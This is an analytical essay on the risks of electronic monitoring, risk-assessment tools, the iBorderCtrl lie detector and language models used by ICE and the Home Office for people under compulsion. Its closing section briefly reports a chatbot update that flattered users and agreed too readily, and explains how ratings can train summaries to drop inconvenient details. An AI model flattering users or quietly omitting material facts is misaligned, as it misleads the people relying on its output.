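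Real faults are probably not independent from day to day. A tall building that reflects satellite signals on Monday can do so again on Tuesday. The next table keeps the average daily risk at 1% but distributes it differently.

| Who has the errors | At least one false alert in 30 days | In a year | Days with a false alert, per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone equally | 26% of people | 97% of people | About 4 |
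| Mostly one person in ten | 12% | 38% | About 33 for that tenth, fewer than one for the rest |
| Only one person in fifty | 2% | 2% | About 183 for those people, none for the rest |

In the second row, a tenth of the wearers have a 9.1% daily risk of a false alert, and the others have a 0.1% risk. In the third, 2% of the wearers have a false alert every other day. Critics who quote the 97% may therefore greatly exaggerate how many people get a false alert and understate how bad the problem is for those who get most of them.

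Clustering also makes a consumer record look much better than it should. Suppose 1,000 customers bought a location tracker with the faults in the third row, and the 20 with bad reception gave up after a week. Those 20 would have had about 70 false alerts in total, instead of about 3,650 over a year. The company could truthfully report that its remaining customers had no false alerts. If a court required 1,000 defendants to wear the same device for a year, they would have about 3,650 false alerts because those with bad reception could not opt out.

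Charles Bobock's experience in Cook County fits this pattern. Chapman and Frazier report that officers came to his home five or six times a month to accuse him of leaving it, and that in May 2022 they handcuffed him five times in eight days. Later that month, officers came to arrest him, saying that his home, a garage, was unsuitable for monitoring. A neighbour offered him a room, and the sheriff's office approved the move. Over the next week or so, he received one text message about signal strength, followed by a visit, but could otherwise walk the dog without complaint. A week is a short time, but the move seems to have stopped the repeated accusations after months of protest had failed to.

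The sheriff's office could sometimes fix bad reception with a home beacon. It had given beacons to 178 people in a programme of about 3,000. Officers told Bobock that he hadn't reached the threshold for one. A spokesperson later said that the nature of the site had prevented installation, but did not explain the threshold.

### False alerts in the field

The best-known American measurements are now several years old. In Cook County, a University of Chicago research lab that supplied the sheriff's office with software and analysis concluded that more than 80% of alerts were false positives. The figure comes from slides that a non-profit group obtained through a freedom of information request. The finding is more credible because the lab was working with the sheriff's office rather than campaigning against it. However, Sanders describes what seems to be the same research as finding that roughly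 80% of alarms were "non-actionable", which could include real but trivial breaches.

Either way, the Cook County figure of 80% is a share of alerts, so it doesn't show how often a typical wearer had a false alert. If wearers rarely break their conditions, most alerts will be false even when the device works fairly well. For example, if a wearer has a false alert on 1% of days and a real breach on one day in 500, about 83% of alerts would be false. The Cook County figure does suggest that when an alert hasn't been checked, the wearer is probably where they are supposed to be.

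Call-centre staff checked the alerts before anyone acted, and could note the problem, phone the wearer, sound a siren on the device or have officers sent. The alerts that reached officers may have been more reliable, but nobody could say by how much, because the contractor told Chapman and Frazier that it couldn't separate calls to Cook County's wearers from calls to people monitored elsewhere. Their article relies on people who had had trouble with the programme, so it can't provide an estimate, but it does show how serious the trouble could be. Shannon Ross, who was later acquitted of a gun charge, said officers came more than 20 times in a year and a half. One of them advised him to film himself in his room whenever the monitor wrongly reported him missing.

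The attorney Tracey Harkins recalled a judge responding to an admitted technical failure by saying "GPS is the most reliable thing in the world". There is no way to know where that judge's confidence came from, but most people know GPS from the map on their phone. They notice it mainly when they need directions and can see for themselves whether it is right.

In an article published by the Prison Policy Initiative, a group critical of mass incarceration, Sanders reports that Wisconsin's corrections department lost the GPS signal of 864 monitored people about 57,000 times in May 2017. Sanders converts this to more than two false alarms per person per day. That goes too far, because a lost signal is a gap in the tracking and need not lead anyone to allege a breach. But if only one lost signal in 200 had led to an allegation, the daily rate would have been about 1%, the figure in the illustration.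 The average also doesn't show whether most wearers lost their signal occasionally or a few lost it constantly.

According to Sanders, 94% of the people in Los Angeles County who failed to complete monitoring between 2015 and 2021 went back to jail for a technical violation, not a new arrest. This shows how much can depend on the conditions of monitoring, but not how many violations were due to faulty devices, since some of those people had presumably gone somewhere they weren't allowed to go.

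Devices may have improved since then, but more recent records do not show whether they have. The National Audit Office, Britain's public spending watchdog, counted 28,700 people as tagged in England and Wales in March 2026. It listed the number of breaches that lead to enforcement as "unknown". Officials also lacked data on whether police and probation staff responded to breaches, how quickly, and with what result. Without these records, the government cannot work out how often a false alert led to a warning or an arrest. Serco's contract allows it between 29 and 53 hours to send officials the details of a breach, so a wearer may have to explain where they were two nights earlier.

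### Check-ins by selfie

To check in on SmartLINK, ICE's monitoring app, a person takes a selfie. According to ICE, the app compares it with photographs taken at enrolment. The app also confirms the phone's location at check-in, but Owens and colleagues note that official documents contradict one another about when else it collects location data. If the selfie fails, the agency has no confirmation that the right person checked in, and the failure can look like a missed appointment.

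Owens and colleagues cite records, obtained by campaigners through a lawsuit, showing that 56% of face check-ins failed in a 2016 pilot. ICE now claims 98.5% accuracy and says the system has been independently evaluated. That would be a great improvement, and it would be unfair to judge the current app by a ten-year-old pilot.

Even so, the number of check-ins matters. Suppose 98.5% accuracy means 1.5% of genuine selfies fail, and someone checks in once a week for 651 days. If the failures are independent, that person has a 75% chance of at least one failure. Allowing three attempts at each check-in would cut the chance to about 0.03%, so a simple change to the procedure could do more than a much better algorithm. But the extra attempts help only if the failures are independent. In a dark room or with a scratched camera, the second and third selfies will probably fail as well.

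Owens and colleagues interviewed nine advocates (four attorneys and five community organisers) who had together supported thousands of migrants. One said the phone often did not accept people's selfies. The same advocate described clients who had to leave important meetings to check in and who, when the app failed, panicked because they expected to be arrested. Another said a client had lost three jobs because of check-ins during working hours.

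Interviews with nine advocates are too few to estimate a failure rate, and they are likely to overrepresent failures because people seek out advocates when something has gone wrong. The researchers acknowledge that advocates' accounts may differ from migrants' own. They chose not to interview migrants because of news reports that ICE had targeted people who criticised it publicly. Fear of retaliation would also affect any attempt by ICE to learn about faults from the people it monitors.

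One advocate said that some people get fed up and cut off the monitor or delete the app. A customer who quits a product disappears from the company's data, but the agency records a monitored migrant who quits as having broken the rules, even if the reason was a device that kept failing.

### ICE's return to ankle monitors

In March 2025, ICE had 183,884 people in its monitoring programme. At least 159,959 used SmartLINK and 17,689 wore ankle monitors. On 9 June that year, an internal memo told staff to put ankle monitors on people in the programme "whenever possible", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *ICE moves to shackle some 180,000 immigrants with GPS ankle monitors* (2025). The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE expands use of ankle monitors for immigrants* adds, citing a legal complaint, that pregnant women were to wear a wrist device instead.

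According to ICE data in *Over 50,000 People Are on ICE Ankle Monitors* (Kocher, 2026), the number of people on ankle monitors had reached 53,192 by 11 July 2026. Total enrolment stayed about the same, so ICE was mostly changing how it monitored people rather than monitoring more of them. DHS told Terpstra that ankle monitors let officers track people more accurately than the app does.

A GPS monitor may well track people better than the app does, but it won't necessarily produce fewer false alerts. The app checks a person only at certain times. A GPS monitor has to hold a charge, keep its signal and locate the wearer correctly all day and night, so an error too rare to matter at a weekly check-in can matter a good deal on a monitor.

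The people wearing the monitors have changed too. Biometric Update's *ICE's expanding use of ankle monitors ignites surveillance, privacy concerns* reports that ICE previously reserved them for high-risk cases and people with a history of breaking the rules. If the new wearers break the rules less often, a larger share of alerts will be false, even from the same device. In the earlier illustration, 83% of alerts were false when breaches occurred on one day in 500. If breaches occurred on one day in 5,000, 98% would be false. An officer used to the earlier wearers' alerts would trust the new ones too much.

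A class action filed in June 2026 asks a federal court in Washington to strike down the policy and restore case-by-case decisions. According to the Amica Center for Immigrant Rights' *Lawsuit targets new ICE rule causing widespread harm through GPS monitoring* (2026), most of the plaintiffs are working mothers. They report pain, bleeding and lost sleep, and many have missed work because of check-ins and faulty devices. These are one side's allegations, but they resemble what the advocates told Owens and colleagues.

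### Studies of tagging and reoffending

The best evidence for electronic monitoring comes from people who had little or no choice about it. *Criminal Recidivism after Prison and Electronic Monitoring* (Di Tella and Schargrodsky, 2009) compared people in Argentina who had been in prison with others who had been on monitors. Of the former prisoners, 22% reoffended, compared with 13% of those who had been monitored.

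A simple comparison would be misleading because judges may choose monitoring for people who seem less dangerous. But the courts assigned detainees to judges at random, and some judges allowed monitoring much more readily than others. Similar detainees could therefore be treated differently depending on their judge, which lets the researchers isolate the effect of monitoring. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Electronic Monitoring Program in the Province of Buenos Aires* summarises the later published estimate as a fall of 11 to 16 percentage points. In France, where courts adopted monitoring at different times, Henneguelle, Monnery and Kensey found that replacing prison with monitoring reduced reconviction by 6 to 7 percentage points after five years.

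All of these results compare monitoring with prison. They may show that prison makes people more likely to reoffend, but they don't establish that a tag helps someone who would otherwise have gone free. *Impact Evaluation of the Acquisitive Crime Electronic Monitoring Project* (Sinclair and McAlonan, 2025), a British study, comes closer to testing that. It covered people who had to wear a GPS tag for up to 12 months when they left prison after sentences of a year or more for theft or robbery. Among the men, 26.2% reoffended within a year, compared with 33.2% of similar prison leavers outside the project.

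Compulsion improved this evidence in one respect by preventing people from volunteering or declining, so the tagged group wasn't made up of people who were keen to reform. The project also did not routinely tell wearers that researchers would evaluate it, which gave them less reason to behave differently for the study. The comparison still depends on matching people by recorded characteristics, so unrecorded differences may remain.

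*Assessing the effectiveness of Radio Frequency Electronic Monitoring* (Brunton-Smith, 2026) found that radio tags reduced reoffending while people on community and suspended sentences in England and Wales were wearing them. But Sinclair and McAlonan cite a 2020 review that found no significant overall effect of GPS monitoring, and Sanders cites research by the non-profit MDRC in which pretrial monitoring neither improved court attendance nor reduced arrests. On balance, tagging probably reduces reoffending for some groups, especially when it replaces prison.

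### Whether a tag works and whether it is safe to wear

Tagging can reduce burglary and still subject wearers to false accusations in the middle of the night. The reoffending studies measure whether monitoring achieves its purpose, but their results don't show how often officers visit wearers by mistake. Measuring wearers' safety requires other data, such as false alerts per month, wrongful arrests, injuries and lost jobs.

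The British evaluation found no detectable change in how often tagged people went back to prison for breaking their release conditions. If false alerts had often sent people back, that rate should have risen, so the result is mildly reassuring. But tagging might also have prevented some returns to prison by improving behaviour, offsetting any caused by false alerts. The rate also excludes the lesser consequences of false alerts, including visits, phone calls and nights spent worrying.

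A tag may even protect its wearer. The project gave police the locations of tagged people near reported thefts and robberies, and Sinclair and McAlonan estimate that this could have led to about 16,000 fewer arrests, probably because officers ruled out suspects sooner. Someone with a criminal record might welcome proof that they were at home during a burglary. The evaluation lists GPS drift among the project's risks, since inaccurate location data could place an innocent wearer at the scene.

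Even a safety record from people who could not refuse a tag does not automatically transfer to others who cannot refuse one. According to the National Audit Office, in England and Wales a breach by someone recently released from prison may lead to a conversation with a probation officer, a change of conditions, a formal warning or a return to prison. For someone on immigration bail, the possible outcomes include detention for removal from the country. The same false alert from the same tag could therefore harm the second person far more, and premise 4 would fail even though both people had to wear the tag.

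Some harm doesn't depend on errors. In a 2021 survey cited in The Nation's *ICE Is Subjecting a Record Number of Asylum Seekers to Electronic Monitoring*, 90% of respondents said their ankle monitors had harmed their physical health, and 20% had received electric shocks. People with injuries may have been more likely to answer, so these percentages are a poor guide to wearers in general. But anyone whose fitness watch gives them a rash can take it off, so safety records for fitness watches would contain few injuries from two years of continuous wear.

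Monitoring also has a different purpose for immigrants, which is mainly to make sure that they attend hearings and comply with the conditions of their release. Owens and colleagues report that 95% of people on electronic monitoring attended their final hearings, compared with 83% of migrants generally in an earlier study. But in that earlier study, 96% of those with lawyers attended all their hearings, and a US government watchdog has found that ICE's compliance figures are misleadingly positive. The plaintiffs in the class action say that ICE had already judged them neither dangerous nor likely to flee. If so, a monitor could do little to improve their attendance, but it could still raise false alerts about them.

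## Risk assessment and behaviour under compulsion

Before anyone is fitted with an ankle monitor, a judge or an officer has to decide whether the person is likely to flee or commit a crime. In much of the United States, a risk assessment tool helps with that decision by producing a score. More than 60% of Americans live in places that use these tools, according to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025).

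A face matcher's errors depend on things like light and the angle of the head. A tool that relies on what people say, or how they look while saying it, has a further weakness, because people may behave differently when the result can harm them. For such a tool, Premise 3 requires volunteers and coerced subjects to be alike in how they answer questions, as well as in who they are.

### From answers to a score

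*Making Sense of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, from the American defence lawyers' association NACDL, describes the tools that courts use before trial as "basically mathematical recipes". Analysts use the records of past defendants to identify which facts were associated with a missed court date or a new arrest. Each of those facts earns points, and the total puts a new defendant in a category such as low, moderate or high risk. The judge sees the category when choosing between release, release with conditions, money bail and jail.

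Some of the facts used in risk assessment come from official records, such as age, convictions and earlier failures to appear. Others come from an interview or a questionnaire, such as housing, work, drug use and attitudes to crime. The Intercept (2020) reported that Kentucky's tool treated people without a permanent address as high risk. A defendant can't change a recorded conviction, but can claim to be living with a cousin. *A review of applicant faking in selection interviews* (Melchers, Roulin and Buehl, 2020) concludes that most job applicants fake at least to some degree, and defendants have more at stake than job applicants do.

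The usual measure of accuracy is the *area under the curve* (AUC). Pick at random one person who was rearrested and one who was not. The AUC is the chance that the first had the higher score, with ties counting as half:

AUC = P(*S*₁ > *S*₀) + ½ P(*S*₁ = *S*₀)

Here *S*₁ is the score of the person who was rearrested and *S*₀ the score of the person who was not. If two people with scores of 5 and 3 were rearrested and three people with scores of 4, 2 and 1 were not, there are six possible pairs. The rearrested person has the higher score in five of them, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Tossing a coin would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

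The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same when everyone's score shifts by the same amount. For example, a questionnaire's scores might follow a bell curve, with a cut-off that flags the riskiest 16% of volunteers. If everyone under compulsion understated their risk enough to lower their score by 0.45 of a standard deviation, the same cut-off would flag only about 7% of them, but the AUC would not change. An agency that noticed the drop might lower the cut-off until it flagged 16% again. Anyone who had answered honestly while the others understated their risk would then have a 29% chance of being flagged.

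### Job applicants

Psychologists have measured this kind of shading most thoroughly in job applicants. Birkeland, Manson and colleagues (2006), in *A Meta-analytic Investigation of Applicant Faking on Personality Measures*, combined 33 studies comparing the personality scores of applicants and non-applicants. On average, applicants scored 0.45 standard deviations higher on conscientiousness and 0.44 higher on emotional stability, but only 0.13 higher on openness and 0.11 higher on extraversion. A gap of 0.45 means that the average applicant scored above about 67% of non-applicants.

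The pattern changed with the job, for example in sales, which suggests that applicants exaggerate whatever they think the employer wants, rather than that conscientious people simply apply for more jobs. *Faking by actual applicants on personality tests* (Hu and Connelly, 2021) addressed that possibility more directly by combining 20 studies in which the same people took a test once as applicants and once with little at stake. The gaps were 0.59 for conscientiousness and 0.44 for extraversion, according to *Does faking make personality assessments useless in higher education admissions?* (ITB Academic Tests, 2026). They were larger in studies where people took the test as applicants first, possibly because people who answer honestly first feel bound by those answers.

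If all applicants exaggerated equally on personality tests, employers could correct for it by raising the pass mark. *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings*, by Loy, Christiansen and colleagues, examines whether scores still predict the intended outcomes when a job is at stake. In matched studies, the correlation between test and outcome was 0.27 when little was at stake and 0.12 when a job was. For a yes-or-no outcome that splits people evenly, those correlations correspond to AUCs of roughly 0.65 and 0.57. So applicants must exaggerate by different amounts, which changes their ranking. The unmatched studies, which are far more numerous, show a much smaller drop, from 0.17 to 0.13, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

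A 2025 review, *Faking on personality assessments in high-stakes settings*, accepts that faking lowers validity but finds that the assessments still have useful predictive power. Loy and colleagues recommend treating low-stakes evidence as provisional until an employer has data from real applicants. That is sensible advice for prisons too, although a job applicant, unlike a prisoner, is free to leave.

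### Prisoners' questionnaires

The studies mostly haven't found that prisoners slant their answers even more than applicants do. These findings count against the view that compulsion always ruins a measurement.

Prisons use the Self-Appraisal Questionnaire, which offenders fill in about themselves, to predict reoffending and assign people to programmes. *The myth of offenders' deception on self-report measure predicting recidivism* (Loza, Loza Fanous and Heseltine, 2007) compared 429 offenders who had volunteered to complete the questionnaire for research with 75 who completed it for an early-release assessment. In a second study, another 106 people completed it twice, once after being told that their answers were for research and once after being told that their answers would affect their release. The paper concluded from both studies that the questionnaire is not vulnerable to lying.

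With groups of 429 and 75, the margin of error is about a quarter of a standard deviation. A shift as large as the applicants' 0.45 would probably have shown up, but one of 0.2 could have been missed. The second study has a different weakness, since telling someone in an experiment that their release depends on a form is not the same as making it depend on the form. Prisoners may also not believe that their answers are only for research. If they were equally guarded both times, the comparison would show no difference, however much they were hiding.

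Prisoners' written answers about themselves predicted what they later did. *The Self-appraisal Questionnaire* followed 91 Canadian men for five years after they completed the form and found it at least as good a predictor as four measures that clinicians administered. Kroner, Mills and Morgan (2006), in *Socially desirable responding and the measurement of violent and criminal risk*, found that a tendency to give flattering answers did not harm prediction among 76 men in custody. Mills, Loza and Kroner (2003), in *Predictive Validity Despite Social Desirability*, found that, among 124 men, those who tried least to look good were the most likely to reoffend.

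Correctional Service of Canada's *Do offenders lie* (2014) draws on research of this kind to call concerns about dishonesty "largely unfounded", and supports the service's continued use of self-reports as an efficient way to collect information. A later meta-analysis, *Do impression management and self-deception distort self-report measures* (2018), found that offenders who were more inclined to manage the impression they made reported fewer risk factors, but the correlation was only −0.16, and about −0.07 after a correction for unpublished studies. However, incentives affected the size of the correlation, and the meta-analysis advises caution when the answers have consequences.

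Even a correlation of zero would show only that prisoners who score high on an impression management scale don't report fewer problems than the rest. It wouldn't show that prisoners answer as they would with nothing at stake, because if they all understated their problems by the same amount, the correlation could be zero and the average still badly wrong.

A questionnaire can work for one purpose and fail for another, as Mark Howard and Gerard van Doorn found in a study of 1,858 offenders in Australia. The offenders described their attitudes to crime before and after a treatment programme. Palo Alto University's *Self-Reported anti-social attitudes may not be a valid indicator of risk* summarises the results. Some of the scores predicted reoffending both before and after treatment. Attitudes improved markedly on average, but the people whose answers improved most were no less likely to reoffend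 than the others.

Howard and van Doorn think the simplest explanation is that the answers changed for some reason other than a change in attitudes. Someone finishing a programme has good reason to sound reformed, particularly if parole may depend on progress. The data can't rule out that attitudes really improved without changing behaviour. Either way, a parole board would be wrong to take the improvement as a sign of lower risk, even though the same questionnaire ranks people usefully at a single sitting.

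These findings modestly support using self-reports with coerced subjects. That support comes from studies of offenders, and nobody could have predicted it from the results for job applicants.

### iBorderCtrl

The European Union's Horizon 2020 research programme funded iBorderCtrl, a project whose lie detector was meant to judge travellers' honesty from their faces. It would interview people from outside the EU before they reached a land border. *Intelligent Deception Detection through Machine Based Interviewing* (O'Shea, Crockett and colleagues, 2018) describes the first stage of its development.

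A uniformed cartoon border guard appears on a screen and asks questions while a webcam films the traveller. Software tracks 38 features of the face, such as whether the left eye is half closed, and summarises them for each second of video. A neural network, trained on examples of people lying and telling the truth, then gives each second a score between −1 (truthful) and +1 (deceptive). The system averages the scores for each answer and classifies the answer as deceptive if the average is 0.05 or more and truthful if it is −0.05 or less. It leaves anything in between unclassified.

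The examples came from 32 volunteers. Fifteen packed a suitcase with holiday things and answered 13 questions as themselves. The other 17 lied to the cartoon guard, using a false name and a short life story they had been given. An accomplice of the researchers had hidden a mock forbidden item in a perfume box in each of their suitcases, such as soap powder to represent drugs or a test tube to represent an infectious disease. Some of the volunteers with the test tube had also watched a video about biological weapons, to raise the emotional stakes.

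In the first test, the network classified about 97% of the video correctly, but it had trained on other seconds of the same people's interviews. When the researchers held back one liar and one truth-teller at a time and trained it on everyone else, average accuracy fell to 74% for the liars and 76% for the truth-tellers. Accuracy for individuals ranged from 10% to 100%. Much of the system's apparent skill therefore disappeared with new volunteers in the same room, before any test at a border.

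The researchers ran that second test on only nine pairs. If we treat the nine liars as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the network's average accuracy on them runs from about 47% to 100%, which includes the 50% expected from guessing. Pooling all 18 results gives a range of about 60% to 89%, so the network probably did detect some difference between liars and truth-tellers, though not necessarily the lying itself. Seven of the liars were women, compared with three of the truth-tellers, and a rule that called every woman a liar and every man honest would have classified about 59% of the 32 volunteers correctly. O'Shea and colleagues acknowledge that the imbalance in sex and ethnicity might have influenced the results, and they planned to collect more data from a more diverse group.

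A larger and better balanced group of volunteers would fix those faults, but the volunteers would still be acting. O'Shea and colleagues assume that states such as stress, anxiety and mental effort drive a liar's facial movements. In their experiment, stress and effort mostly fell on the liars, who had to remember an invented life, while the truth-tellers had nothing to fear or invent. At a real border, an honest traveller may be terrified of being sent back or struggling to give dates in a second language. If the network has learned to recognise strain, it will classify that traveller as lying.

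It is harder to predict how real liars would fare. Fear of detention might make them easier to catch than volunteers with soap powder, but some will have practised. Research on job applicants gives one reason to distrust acted behaviour in general. On pencil-and-paper tests, Birkeland and colleagues found smaller differences among real applicants than an earlier meta-analysis had found among people told to fake. People who bend the truth for their own benefit therefore produce measurably different results from people playing a part for a researcher.

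Sánchez-Monedero and Dencik (2019) critically examine the project's assumptions and place it in the long history of lie detection, much of which consists of disputed theories about which bodily signs indicate lying. The developers respond that their network doesn't need a theory because it learns from examples which combinations of movements go with lying. That is a reasonable reply to doubts about a particular sign, such as whether liars look away. But without a theory, those examples are the only reason to believe the system detects lies, and nobody in them lied to get across a border.

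Half the people in the test were lying. If only 100 of 100,000 travellers were lying and the system kept its accuracy, it would catch about 74 of them and accuse about 24,400 honest people, so roughly one accusation in 330 would be right.

Volunteer studies can't supply the missing evidence, because no ethics committee would let researchers threaten participants with deportation to measure the effect on their eyelid movements. O'Shea and colleagues had participants confirm their consent again after the interview. In the finished system, by contrast, travellers who registered in advance would be "required (subject to providing informed consent)" to take the interview, which leaves unclear what happens to someone who refuses. The Intercept (2019) reported that outsiders who obtained the project's documents received hundreds of pages, many of them completely blacked out.

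### Outcomes that nobody observes

The obvious remedy is to test a tool on the people it will be used on. Researchers have done this for the Public Safety Assessment, one of the most widely used American pretrial tools. *Public safety assessment*, a study of 164,597 Kentucky cases, found that the tool's predictive accuracy was about what the field generally accepts. The study covered real defendants whose liberty was at stake, so it is much better evidence about courtroom use than a survey of satisfied customers.

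The evidence still has gaps. The largest exists because courts can jail defendants, and nobody can observe whether a jailed person would have missed a court date or committed a crime if released. Suppose judges release 50 of 200 defendants with high risk scores, and police rearrest ten of the 50. The observed rearrest rate is 20%, but the judges may have chosen those 50 because they had a job to return to or a parent in the courtroom. If all 200 had been released, the rate could have been anywhere from 5% to 80%, depending on how many of the other 150 were rearrested.

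Consumer data lose people who stop using a product, whereas court data lose the defendants whom judges detain. This may make a good risk assessment tool look bad, because the high scorers who remain in the data are the ones a judge had some reason to trust. Researchers can narrow the range of plausible error rates where courts assign cases to judges at random, as in the Argentine study of monitoring. A judge who released 180 of 200 similar defendants would leave only 20 outcomes unknown.

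The recorded outcomes are arrests rather than crimes. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026), in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, point out that arrest records reflect surveillance, detection and recording as well as offending, so a tool's agreement with them does not show that it measures dangerousness. For example, suppose two districts each have 1,000 people, 200 of whom commit a crime. If police catch half of the offenders in the first district and a quarter in the second, they make 100 arrests in the first and 50 in the second. A tool that scored people only by where they lived would have an AUC of 0.59 for predicting arrest and exactly 0.5 for predicting crime.

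Criminal records are the only kind of input that a defendant can't fake, but they contain error that comes from the police. A million more arrest records from the same districts would make the 0.59 figure more precise without removing that error. Leaving out the interview protects a tool against lying but makes it depend more heavily on past policing.

A compulsory sample corrects some faults of a voluntary one. It includes people who would not have volunteered, and it shows how they answer when their answers have consequences. But whoever coerces people usually also decides which of them to release and which of their actions to record, and those decisions shape the data.

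### When judges and officers have the score

An accurate score changes nothing until somebody acts on it, and what people do with it has varied a great deal.

Kentucky made risk assessment mandatory before trial. If judges had always followed the recommendations attached to the scores, the release rate for low- and moderate-risk defendants would have risen by 37 percentage points, according to an issue brief from the American Constitution Society (2018). Megan Stevenson, a law professor and economist, found that releases increased only slightly and that the change faded as judges returned to their old habits. A 2019 study cited by The Intercept found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a moderate score and set cash bail when the defendant was Black. Stevenson attributed this to judges reading "moderate" as low risk for white defendants and as a sign of higher risk for Black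 defendants.

So the same score led to different treatment, and no test of the tool's accuracy could have detected this. Effects also faded in Texas. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) compared cases just before and just after a large county introduced risk assessment overnight. Pretrial detention fell by 8.5%, but the effect was gone within two months. *Judging Risk* found that judges' use of Virginia's tool in sentencing varied widely, though some people regard the tool as a national model.

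New Jersey is the usual counterexample, because pretrial detention there fell steeply after the state introduced an algorithmic risk assessment. That result deserves weight, but Liu and colleagues warn that jurisdictions often adopt such tools alongside wider reforms, which makes it hard to tell what the tool itself contributed.

ICE used its own risk tool, the Risk Classification Assessment, to help decide whom to detain. Officers worked through a series of questions, and the software recommended detention or release, or referred the case to a supervisor. In June 2017 ICE removed the option to recommend release. Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, found that the tool then recommended detention in more than nine cases out of ten. ICE confirmed the change in a statement included in Vice's *ICE modified its risk assessment software so it automatically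 recommends detention*.

Officers could still order release against the tool's advice. Because the change was sudden, Hausman could compare decisions made before and after it, much as Sloan and colleagues did in Texas. Releases fell from about 10% of all decisions to about 5%. Supervisors also became more likely to overrule officers who ordered release against the recommendation.

A court complaint in *New York Civil Liberties Union v. United States Immigration and Customs Enforcement* cites a more dramatic increase, with the number of people without a criminal history whom ICE booked into detention tripling in 2017 to more than 43,000. That number would also rise if ICE arrested more people without criminal records, so Hausman's comparison is the better guide to the effect of the software change.

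Lawyers and political scientists doubted ICE's tool well before Hausman's study. Evans and Koulish (2020), in *Manipulating Risk*, were the first outsiders to obtain its algorithm, and they argue that political preferences drove its recommendations, rather than the risk of flight or danger it was supposed to measure. An elected government may be entitled to detain more people and to write that policy into its software, but if it does, the tool's recommendation is an instruction, and evidence about predictive accuracy doesn't support it.

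Premise 2 fails here, but the failure is easy to miss because the tool kept its name and the same officers used it. If ICE left the underlying risk scores alone, the AUC would have been identical before and after the change, because it measures how well the scores rank people, not what the software recommends at each score. Every figure in a validation study from May 2017 would have remained correct even though releases fell by half.

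Judges in Kentucky largely ignored a tool that favoured release, while ICE officers largely followed one that favoured detention. Both groups could override their tools, but judges are independent, whereas a supervisor can reverse an ICE officer's decision. An agency that promises a human will make the final decision should therefore have to show how often its staff disagree with the software and what happens to those who do.

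## Language models tested on the public and used by enforcement agencies

Premise 2, that the deployed system is the same as the one tested, was false for ICE's risk tool but looks more plausible for language models, because agencies often buy them from the companies behind consumer chatbots such as ChatGPT. American immigration officials use language models to summarise tips from the public, and British officials use them to summarise asylum interviews.

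### How consumers shape a model

A language model first learns to predict text. Its developer then adjusts it to give the kind of answers people want, a stage called *post-training*. Zhou (2026), in *The Post-training Process OpenAI Used for ChatGPT*, credits this stage with making ChatGPT much better than the earlier GPT-3.

Much of post-training relies on preferences. People compare two answers to the same request and choose the better one. A second program, the *reward model*, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score, *r*. A common formula for the chance that people prefer answer A to answer B is

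P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*_A − *r*_B))

Two answers with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen, and an answer that leads by one point has about a 73% chance. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers with high scores. Paid raters can supply the choices, and so can consumers who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

Suppose raters who haven't read an interview compare two summaries of it, and 73% of the time they prefer the shorter one because it is clearer, though it leaves out that the interpreter got a date wrong. The reward model would score the shorter summary one point higher, and training would push the language model towards leaving such details out. Ratings can also reward flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model agree with users too readily, and later said that a training signal based on users' thumbs-up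 and thumbs-down ratings may have contributed.

Developers also learn from failures after release. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes testing models internally, then releasing them with monitoring and safeguards against misuse. On its safety page, which the Longterm Wiki saved in March 2026, the company says, "We use real-world feedback to help make our AI safer and more helpful."

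OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. The model failed in ways that earlier tests had missed, so the company paused access and built new tests from those failures. OpenAI reports that improving the model's results on these tests "led to safer behavior once deployed in production".

The users in that case worked inside the company, so it is not evidence from consumer use, though it is still a good argument for learning from real use. But the same post recommends that tests reflect the tasks a model will perform in deployment. By that standard, a department that wants to use a model to summarise asylum interviews should test it on asylum interviews.

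### What an agency changes

The model is only one part of the system an agency runs. The agency or its contractor also writes standing instructions, known as a *prompt*, and decides which documents the model receives. If told to summarise an interview in five lines, the same model will leave out details that it would include in a two-page summary.

Content filters can also differ between consumer and agency systems. Developers filter consumer chatbots for graphic violence and sexual content, but an asylum interview may describe torture or rape. If an agency keeps such a filter, a summary of the interview could omit the events on which the claim depends. An agency that loosens the filter is using a system that consumers have not tested.

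Outsiders may not know which model an agency uses. *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, an October 2026 report by the British digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, identifies the model behind the Home Office's asylum tools as GPT-4o. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) identifies it as GPT-4, an older model from 2023. According to Illingworth's *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (2026), no published government document names the model.

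The biggest change is in who uses the system and who bears its errors.

| | Consumer chatbot | ICE tip summaries | Home Office interview summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the text | Usually the user | A member of the public who reports someone | The department, from its interview with the claimant |
| Who reads the answer | The user | A tip-line analyst | A caseworker |
| Whom an error mostly harms | The user | The person named in the tip | The claimant |
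| Whether that person sees the answer | Yes | Almost certainly not | No |

Premise 2 fails more obviously in an example from prisons. Securus Technologies, which provides phone services to American prisons, said in late 2025 that it had trained a model on seven years of recorded calls by people in Texas prisons and was piloting its AI tools to look for planned crimes. A model trained on prisoners' speech may well suit the task better than a consumer chatbot, but the chatbot's record then provides very little evidence about that model.

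### Tips to ICE

ICE's system for processing tips is closer to the consumer product. ICE bought it from the data company Palantir and began using it in May 2025, according to *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, an entry in DHS's AI inventory. A language model writes a short English summary of each online tip, whatever its original language, and recommends a category from a fixed list. Analysts can then find urgent cases faster.

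The system uses commercially available models that their makers trained on public data, with no additional training on agency data. This supports premise 2 with respect to the model itself. It also helps protect privacy, since tips contain names and accusations that should not be used to train a chatbot. But the model has not been specially prepared to read accusations by strangers, some of whom may be mistaken or malicious, and ICE's use of it doesn't provide the kind of feedback that improves consumer models.

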